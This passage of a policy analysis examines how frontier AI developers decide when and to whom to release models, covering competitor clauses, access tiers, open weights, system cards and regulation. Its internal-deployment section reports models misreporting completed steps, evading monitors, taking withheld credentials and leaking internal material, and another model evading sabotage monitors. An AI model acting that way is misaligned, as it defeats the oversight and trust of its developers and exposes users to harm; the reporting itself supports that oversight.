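| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead |
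| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

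Neither duty to delay applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. This fits Anthropic's view that pausing would then achieve little, but it also means that one careless competitor is enough to remove both duties. A lack of information can also remove them, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. With Claude Opus 4, by contrast, it took precautions because it couldn't rule out a danger.

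Unlike most competitor clauses, the last commitment obliges Anthropic to try to improve when a rival does better. GovAI would like other companies to copy it.

### Baseline drift

Comparing each version only with the previous one, a mistake OpenAI risked with GPT-2, can hide a large increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases is 10% riskier than the model before it, the tenth is 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10). Nobody can measure risk precisely enough to be sure that each increase is 10%, and if it is really 15%, the tenth release is about four times as risky as the original.

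A fixed baseline solves this problem. A developer that compared every model with the original and allowed an increase in risk of at most 50% would stop at the fifth release, which would be 61% riskier than the original. By then it might have good reasons to accept more risk, since the benefits may have grown faster than the risk, but it would have to state them openly.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure uplift against fixed baselines, so their thresholds for dangerous ability should not drift just because models in general improve. But their competitor clauses can still let standards drift when the companies decide how strong the safeguards must be.

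Suppose the safeguards of three developers fail against 1%, 2% and 10% of attacks. If the first two only had to stay slightly ahead of the third, both could let their failure rates rise to 9%. The average failure rate would more than double, from 4.3% to 9.3%, even though both would still have better safeguards than the third. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, if OpenAI interprets "meaningfully" strictly and considers what happens if other developers follow its example.

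Comparing a new system with existing ones doesn't have to lower standards if the comparison is with good practice and not with the most careless competitor. European transport regulation, for example, includes a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art.

### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's main defence of its competitor rules is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. The effect of a lone pause depends on how far behind the others are. If a careless rival is three months behind, a six-month pause delays the arrival of a dangerous ability by at most three months. For the rest of the pause, only the careless rival's version is available.

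One useful measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models. By October 2025, its estimate had fallen to around three months on average. In December 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leader among them on Artificial Analysis' index was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

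Open-weight models can also gain dangerous skills quickly. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot, its developer, had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, and without that step the score would have been 90.5%. A leading developer therefore can't assume that its followers' models will stay harmless for long, even if those followers take some care.

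These facts support Anthropic's argument, but a lag of a few months on a general index may understate the leaders' advantage. Such an index covers only models that outsiders can test, and models with similar general ability can differ widely in the skill that matters for a particular risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews Anthropic's August report, which describes an unreleased model called Model 2. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

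The followers' pace also depends partly on the leader. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Other developers train models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and use Claude for their own research. Anthropic's discoveries spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI. If the leader stopped, some rivals would probably slow down too, so their future models don't fully meet the condition of existing whatever the leader does. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

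OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a company can pause briefly without serious harm to its competitive position. Three months after OpenAI delayed its largest training run, it had the second-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, because the delay lasted only weeks and other work continued.

Even a lead of a few months can be useful. For two months, only selected partners had Mythos Preview, which gave software owners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Attackers using an open-weight model released three months later would have found fewer flaws left to exploit.

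Fear of falling behind is also a better reason to keep developing models than to release them with weak safeguards. Anthropic planned to use Model 2 only internally, so it could benefit from the model's research ability without offering that ability to the public. Releases bring in the money that pays for research, but a developer can earn much of it with strong safeguards.

Anthropic argues that its presence among the leading developers does enough good to justify the risk. It cites its careful handling of Mythos Preview, its support for some safety laws and the information it publishes. Mowshowitz finds some merit in these claims but observes that the company can't be objective about whether its existence is beneficial. This is a good reason for the board and the trust to judge the argument, and an even stronger reason for someone outside the company to do so.

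### Attempts to slow everyone down

If competition stops each company from being more careful, a rule that applies to all of them could remove the problem. GovAI argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, and thought the company's efforts fell short.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call.

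In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

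The wait addresses the danger that a model could speed up research inside a company before any customer sees it, which a rule about public release would not cover. It would also give evaluators time to examine each model before the company relied on it to build the next one. But it requires a definition of "much stronger". Anthropic found it hard to decide whether its own research had doubled in pace, which suggests that companies would dispute any definition once it began to delay them.

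Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". This is when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, because the executives who backed the September call run companies that would all benefit if new rivals found it harder to catch up. According to The Next Web, safety advocates also criticised a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, saying it was weaker than the main bill already there. Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, although the company said this wording was imprecise and that it would rewrite it.

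However, a waiting period would burden the leading companies most, since a small developer without a much stronger model would not have to wait. The objection is therefore weaker against the wait than against the costs of testing and reporting, which a large company can more easily afford. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of capture by applying the rules only to highly capable models and by letting people without a stake in the companies write the tests.

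Foreign competition is a harder problem, because an American law would not bind developers in China. If American companies had a three-month lead and had to wait 90 days after each of two major advances, the waits would total about twice their lead. The loss would be smaller if followers relied on distilling American models, since the waits would then slow them too. The employees' letter asked for an international effort. Without one, a national rule would face much the same objection as a pause by a single company.

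## Choosing who gets the model and in what form

A developer with doubts about a model can restrict it to its own staff, share it with a few partners, sell it with some subjects blocked, or publish its weights. Wider access usually brings more benefit, but it needs stronger evidence of safety because the developer knows less about who is using the model.

| Form of access | What the developer needs evidence of | Who benefits | What it can undo |
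|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | The model won't damage the company's systems, and thieves can't easily copy it | The developer | It can stop the model, but must repair any damage |
| Selected partners | Partners are honest and can contain the model's mistakes | Partners, and everyone who uses software they repair | It can end access, but partners keep what they learned |
| Vetted users | Identity checks and monitoring catch impostors and stolen accounts | Thousands of professionals | It can close accounts |
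| General availability with blocked topics | Safeguards withstand skilled attackers | Most customers, but few in the blocked fields | It can tighten the blocks or withdraw the model |
| Full general availability | The model adds little danger even without special blocks | All customers | It can add blocks or withdraw the model |
| Open weights | The risk is acceptable after anyone has retrained the model and removed its safeguards | Also people who need privacy, want to change the model or would fail vetting | Nothing |

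The risk of misuse grows towards the bottom of the table, but the risk from the model's own mistakes may be greatest at the top. A model used inside the company that built it may work on internal servers and help write its successor's code.

### Internal deployment as the first decision

Anthropic used to let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much in training that in February 2026 Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review. During the review, only a small group could test the first usable version, and other staff could not run it in the company's coding tools. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems.

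The team ran about a dozen checks at once. It audited the model in invented scenarios, repeated this with a version whose awareness of being tested had been suppressed, and replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found no sign of the model pursuing goals of its own. But the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

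The review missed the worst behaviour, which appeared only during the monitored use that followed. Early versions obtained credentials that staff had withheld, and one posted internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic admitted that when it deployed these versions, it did not know how risky they were. Its automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, the small test group used the model in fewer ways than the whole company did, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.

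A one-day review also has little chance of finding rare behaviour. If the model covered up a broken rule in one session in a million, the team would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a cover-up in 10,000 sessions. Passing the review could therefore justify moving to monitored use, but not trusting the model without monitoring. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse it on earlier versions.

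OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model with Critical abilities, even one it never plans to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a restricted period before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. Monitors check all of Astra's tool use. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI introduced many of these controls only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

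Google DeepMind's framework requires an approved risk assessment before high-risk internal use. Customers and outside researchers can't observe internal use, so they depend on what a company chooses to publish about it.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. In the core of Linux,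 which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Anthropic feared that a general release would help attackers exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them, so it started Project Glasswing. The project gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored hacking requests but did not block them, because that would also have stopped defensive work. The safety of the release therefore depended mostly on the choice of partners.

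Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks it does cover remained low. Anthropic could therefore have sold the model to everyone that day without breaking the policy.

Anthropic said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers before a wider release, and it planned to try them first on a less capable Opus model. It did not say how strong the safeguards had to be. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. It launched Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. The launch came with extensive test results, but outsiders had no earlier standard to judge them against.

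### What the head start achieved

If attackers and defenders get the same tool on the same day, attackers have an advantage. They can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Giving defenders the tool first can offset this delay.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is useful because both counts are for the same browser, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

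Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the number of flaws at each stage.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked the flaw | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed it as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported a serious flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
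| Maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

Some of the reported flaws had not been checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive them directly. People confirmed 62% of the checked flaws as serious, so the model had probably found about 3,900 serious ones. Maintainers had repaired only about 2% of these. This repair count came early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

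For this software, the value of a head start depends more on how fast people can repair flaws than on how fast a model can find them. Giving the model to more organisations that search the same code would mainly add to the flaws waiting for repair. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so a weaker model with a quick repair process can also do a lot of good. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers make repairs.

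### Objections to Project Glasswing

*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an attempt to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. Restricting access did make the model desirable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and points out that selective access lets a company keep dangerous skills from criminals while still selling them. But software makers confirmed and repaired many of the flaws, so Anthropic did not invent the danger, and it could have had a good safety reason for the restriction even if it also profited.

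Another objection is that access was unequal. When a partner fixes widely used software, everyone who installs the fix benefits. But a bank with access can also use the model to examine its own private code, which rival banks without access can't do. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while many of their competitors had to wait. Anthropic reduced this inequality on 2 June by adding 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

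Even with more members, the programme is still open to the objection that a private company was choosing whom to protect first. Anthropic consulted the US government about expanding it, but other countries' citizens have no say over that government either. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. It could publish criteria and hear appeals, though it would still need the developer to supply the model. In an emergency, a quick choice by the company may be better than waiting for an independent body, but this argument gets weaker as the programme becomes permanent.

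### One model in two configurations

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Project Glasswing's members the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version that kept the hacking safeguards but removed those for biology and chemistry.

This arrangement lets a developer match permissions to a person's work. A vaccine researcher can get help with viruses but not with breaking into computers, and the developer can change those permissions without training another model. The public also gets most of the benefit, because in the great majority of sessions Fable 5 never switched to the weaker model and performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

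But the two versions share flaws as well as skills. When Mythos 5 attacked real systems during tests in July, the public version had the same underlying tendencies, and its users depended on the classifiers to contain those tendencies. The split also makes Mythos 5 accounts more valuable to thieves, because someone who takes one over gets past the hacking blocks without a jailbreak.

Fable 5 originally restricted help with building advanced AI by giving deliberately weaker answers without telling users. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the system so that it either refuses or passes the request to a weaker model, and tells the user which.

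Attackers find it harder to get around a restriction they can't detect. But a researcher who unknowingly gets a poor answer may abandon a good idea, and once users learn that a company hides restrictions, they have reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI initially chose much wider access for security work. A week after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company would extend its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Those who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. This was probably less risky for OpenAI than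 it would have been for Anthropic, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in hacking ability.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer checks around a general model, while Daybreak Red provides a model trained specifically for security work. OpenAI measured how often each would complete advanced hacking requests:

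- GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards completed 1.5%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red completed 95.0%.

Removing the outer checks made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused. OpenAI therefore had to train a second model for this work, whereas Anthropic could adjust the safeguards around a single model. The extra training costs money, but a thief who steals a Blue account gets very little help with the most dangerous requests. The test measures how willing a model is to help, not how skilled it is. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and writing up flaws, the specialised model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

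OpenAI became more selective about who got full access with GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies in OpenAI's security programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. The rest of Astra's abilities reached the public much faster. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got the model first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

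Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in October, when it replaced its hand-picked group with three levels of access that security workers can apply for, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
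| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Although the two companies began with opposite principles, both now offer fairly wide access for defence and much narrower access for attack work. A developer's choice of who gets access seems to depend more on how dangerous the model is, and how well the developer can check users, than on the developer's stated views about openness.

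Vetting can confirm who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend, and it can't prevent every account theft. Suppose each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. A team of 25 then has about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one account that year, while a programme with 5,000 users has a 99% chance. Anthropic's limits apply to each organisation, so 100 full red teams would have 7,500 users in total. Anyone running a programme of that size has to assume that some attackers will get in, and needs monitoring that can find them.

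Both companies also require stronger account security. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use physical security keys. Anthropic requires red teams to control their outgoing network traffic, which could help contain a model that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise, as Claude models did in July. But applicants only have to attest that they have such controls, and a careless firm may mistakenly believe that its network is sealed.

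Small organisations need another route, because a rural hospital is unlikely to have a security team that could use these models well. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on behalf of customers if the firm's staff review the results and customers never use the model directly. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in free usage. Organisations outside the United States may still find it harder to get the most powerful tools. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so a European power company's access depends partly on a foreign government.

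### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Publishing a model's weights solves the problem of unequal access more completely than any vetting programme, because nobody has to apply. It also gives the model to everyone a vetting programme would have rejected. They can remove the usual safeguards, so a lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights and survive further training.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a safeguard of this kind with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. By The Next Web's figures, removing cyberattack material from the training cut the model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81%, a loss of only about a sixth of its gain over the previous model.

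The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, two tries at the new 81% success rate would produce at least one success 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a single try before the removal. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that lacks a skill will keep failing at the same task, but the removal clearly left most of the ability intact.

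This is likely because hacking depends heavily on general coding skill. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its programming and reasoning skills, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Removing material from the training data may work better where a dangerous project depends on rare facts that have few other uses. Even then, an attacker might give the model the missing documents or train it on them.

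The 81% score also doesn't show how well the safeguard survives modification, because it was measured before anyone had changed the model. A better test would give skilled engineers the weights and a collection of hacking material, then measure how much money and time they needed to bring the score back to 90.5%. If that cost a few hundred dollars, the safeguard would stop only people who didn't try to remove it, whereas a cost of millions would stop most criminals, though not a wealthy state.

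A developer should run this test before publishing the weights, because it can't act on a bad result afterwards. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the release. During those 12 days outsiders could study the hosted model's behaviour, but without the weights they could not fully test what determined attackers could turn it into.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that people discover a very harmful use of a hypothetical model in its first three months. The damage would be $10 billion if the weights were public, but $500 million if the developer could still withdraw the model. Keeping the weights private for those three months reduces the expected harm from $500 million to $25 million. If publishing them would have brought $100 million in extra benefits over the same period, waiting is clearly better. If the chance is only 1%, waiting prevents $95 million in expected harm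 but gives up $100 million in benefits, so the developer should publish immediately.

Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if people are likely to discover the danger while the model is hosted. An attacker who needs to retrain the model may not discover a harmful use until the weights are public, so three months of hosting without incident would be little evidence that releasing them is safe.

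Alibaba, another Chinese developer, launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported in November. The company claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer may keep weights private to earn more from a model as well as to limit misuse, so the decision alone is weak evidence of caution. Keeping the weights private still lets Alibaba add safeguards to Qwen4-Max or withdraw it, and the company can publish them later if it decides that the benefits justify the risk.

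## Outside review, legal duties and withdrawal after release

Most people a model could harm will never test it, but they can check whether the developer's published argument for releasing it is coherent. Governments can also require developers to put that argument in writing or force them to withdraw a model.

### Five questions for an outsider

Each question below comes with a case from 2026 in which the public answer was incomplete.

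| Question | Incomplete answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a document for the exact version released? | Most of the bug bounty effort that Anthropic cited for Fable 5 went into attacking Opus 4.8 |
| Does each claim have evidence? | Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology fallbacks, but not how many harmful requests the new classifier missed |
| Who tested independently, and with what access? | UK AISI was still working on a long attack when Fable 5 launched |
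| What did the developer withhold? | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| What result would have stopped the release? | Mowshowitz could not tell what biology score would have changed the decision on Mythos 5.2 |

All five cases come from Anthropic because it publishes the most. Critics can't point to gaps in evidence that a developer never publishes, so outsiders should treat a missing answer as worse than a weak one.

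A tester who can only send prompts to the finished product learns about its safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them. To measure that, the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. METR had more access than most, with 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but could publish less of what it saw. Readers therefore have to trust METR's summary, which is still better than trusting the company that sells the model.

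After a release, it is hard to tell whether a test result could have stopped it. If the developer would have released the model whatever the score, the test played no part in the decision, even if it looks impressive in the system card. A developer can show that a test matters by recording, before running it, the score that would stop the release. Thresholds for individual tests help only partly, since a model can meet some and miss others, as Mythos Preview did in biology.

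### GPT-5.4 Pro and its missing system card

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for the hardest tasks. It published a system card only for Thinking. Critics argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research, and said they could find no published safety tests of it.

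The critics found the problem by accident. While testing models on biology research, they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000, and it scored much higher than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, Pro without tools scored 78.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. GPT-5.2 Pro had come out about two months before Opus 4.6, without its own system card. The critics guessed that for those two months the public had been using the leading model for some sensitive biology tasks without published safety results.

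A Pro version appears to have the same weights as the ordinary one, but it uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning and choose the best. For the earlier o3-pro, OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 system card, it called the Thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI didn't state this position explicitly for GPT-5.4 Pro, although its documentation implied it.

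The argument is sound only if OpenAI tests the ordinary model, Thinking, with as much computation as Pro uses. Suppose Thinking solves some dangerous problem in 20% of attempts. If Pro makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct one, it succeeds 83% of the time. Testing Thinking with a single attempt would therefore badly understate what Pro can do. Giving it eight attempts and counting the best would avoid this.

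OpenAI has partly accepted this point. With GPT-5, it ran its biology tests on the Pro version too, because the extra computing power could raise scores and the model was already near the High threshold. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had objected over o3-pro that a system card is meant to cover the whole system, not just the model inside it. He wanted OpenAI to say so if it thought new tests weren't worth the time.

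The critics thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's classifiers also protected it. They objected to the missing evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro fails the first question in the table, and nobody outside OpenAI could answer the other four for it. OpenAI could have supplied most of the missing evidence in a one-page addendum confirming that the weights were the same, stating how many attempts the tests of Thinking allowed, and giving Pro's scores on the tests closest to a threshold.

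### Ratings of safety frameworks

Checking releases one at a time is slow, so some organisations rate the developers' policies instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

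These scores are very low, but the standard came from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already agreed to do. A company that copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best commitments would have earned 75%. Most frameworks named no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which helps explain why outsiders often can't tell what would have stopped a release.

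Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment in writing, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful developer with a short policy would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the standard comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. A company that disagrees with SaferAI about good risk management loses marks. The scores are also dated, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised their frameworks, and Anthropic's 34% was for a policy that still promised a pause.

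The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses companies' conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the Institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
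| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey ranked lowest. Secretive companies may well be less safe, but an index based on disclosure can't easily distinguish bad practice from a failure to disclose. Answering the survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence are both indicators, so part of the score measures cooperation with the Institute or agreement with a cause.

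Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+. The seven reviewers chose their own weights and the Institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Both ratings put Anthropic first, and both found vague thresholds and little independent audit. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because the Index judges frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. The ratings are useful for finding commitments that a company has never made or has dropped, but they can't show that a particular model is safe to release.

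### What the law requires before release

In late 2026 the main legal duties were duties to assess risks and disclose them.

| Rule | What a leading developer must do before release | Power to stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it launches | None, but the state can seek fines | In force since January 2026 |
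| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | None, but the state can seek fines | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that signed the code also send their framework and a report on the model to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model | Duties began in August 2025; the Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement |
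| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing compulsory | None | Agencies finished the voluntary review framework in August |

California's law makes a company's own framework enforceable, including its promises about internal deployment. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what counts as one. Enforceability gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" a pause is much harder to break than a numerical limit. The fines are also small. In the invented example of the new model, $1 million is less than the extra benefit the model brings in three days.

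New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's. The European code comes closest to requiring a full justification, because a company that signs it must explain to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public sees much less of that explanation than the regulator does. Signing is voluntary, and Meta decided not to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

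#### The voluntary federal review

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a review of models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The section of the order that covers this review cannot be used to create a compulsory licence.

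Trump had put off signing an earlier version of the order in May. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* quotes him as worrying that it would get in the way of America's lead, and reports that the administration had considered compulsory reviews. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change from the draft was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Thirty days is long enough for automated tests and some expert attacks on the safeguards, but too short for the long laboratory trials that give the best evidence about biological weapons.

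The agencies finished the framework for testing AI models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. Five Democratic senators asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

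The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret, since a published hacking benchmark would help attackers measure their own tools. But customers can't learn what it tested or what counted as a pass. The government could publish which version it tested, for how long and with what overall result, without revealing any test questions.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer can still be useful,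 provided it is free to publish findings the developer dislikes.

#### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published the confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Those terms help explain why safety advocates thought the bill too weak. If evaluators need no licence, a developer can look for a lenient one.

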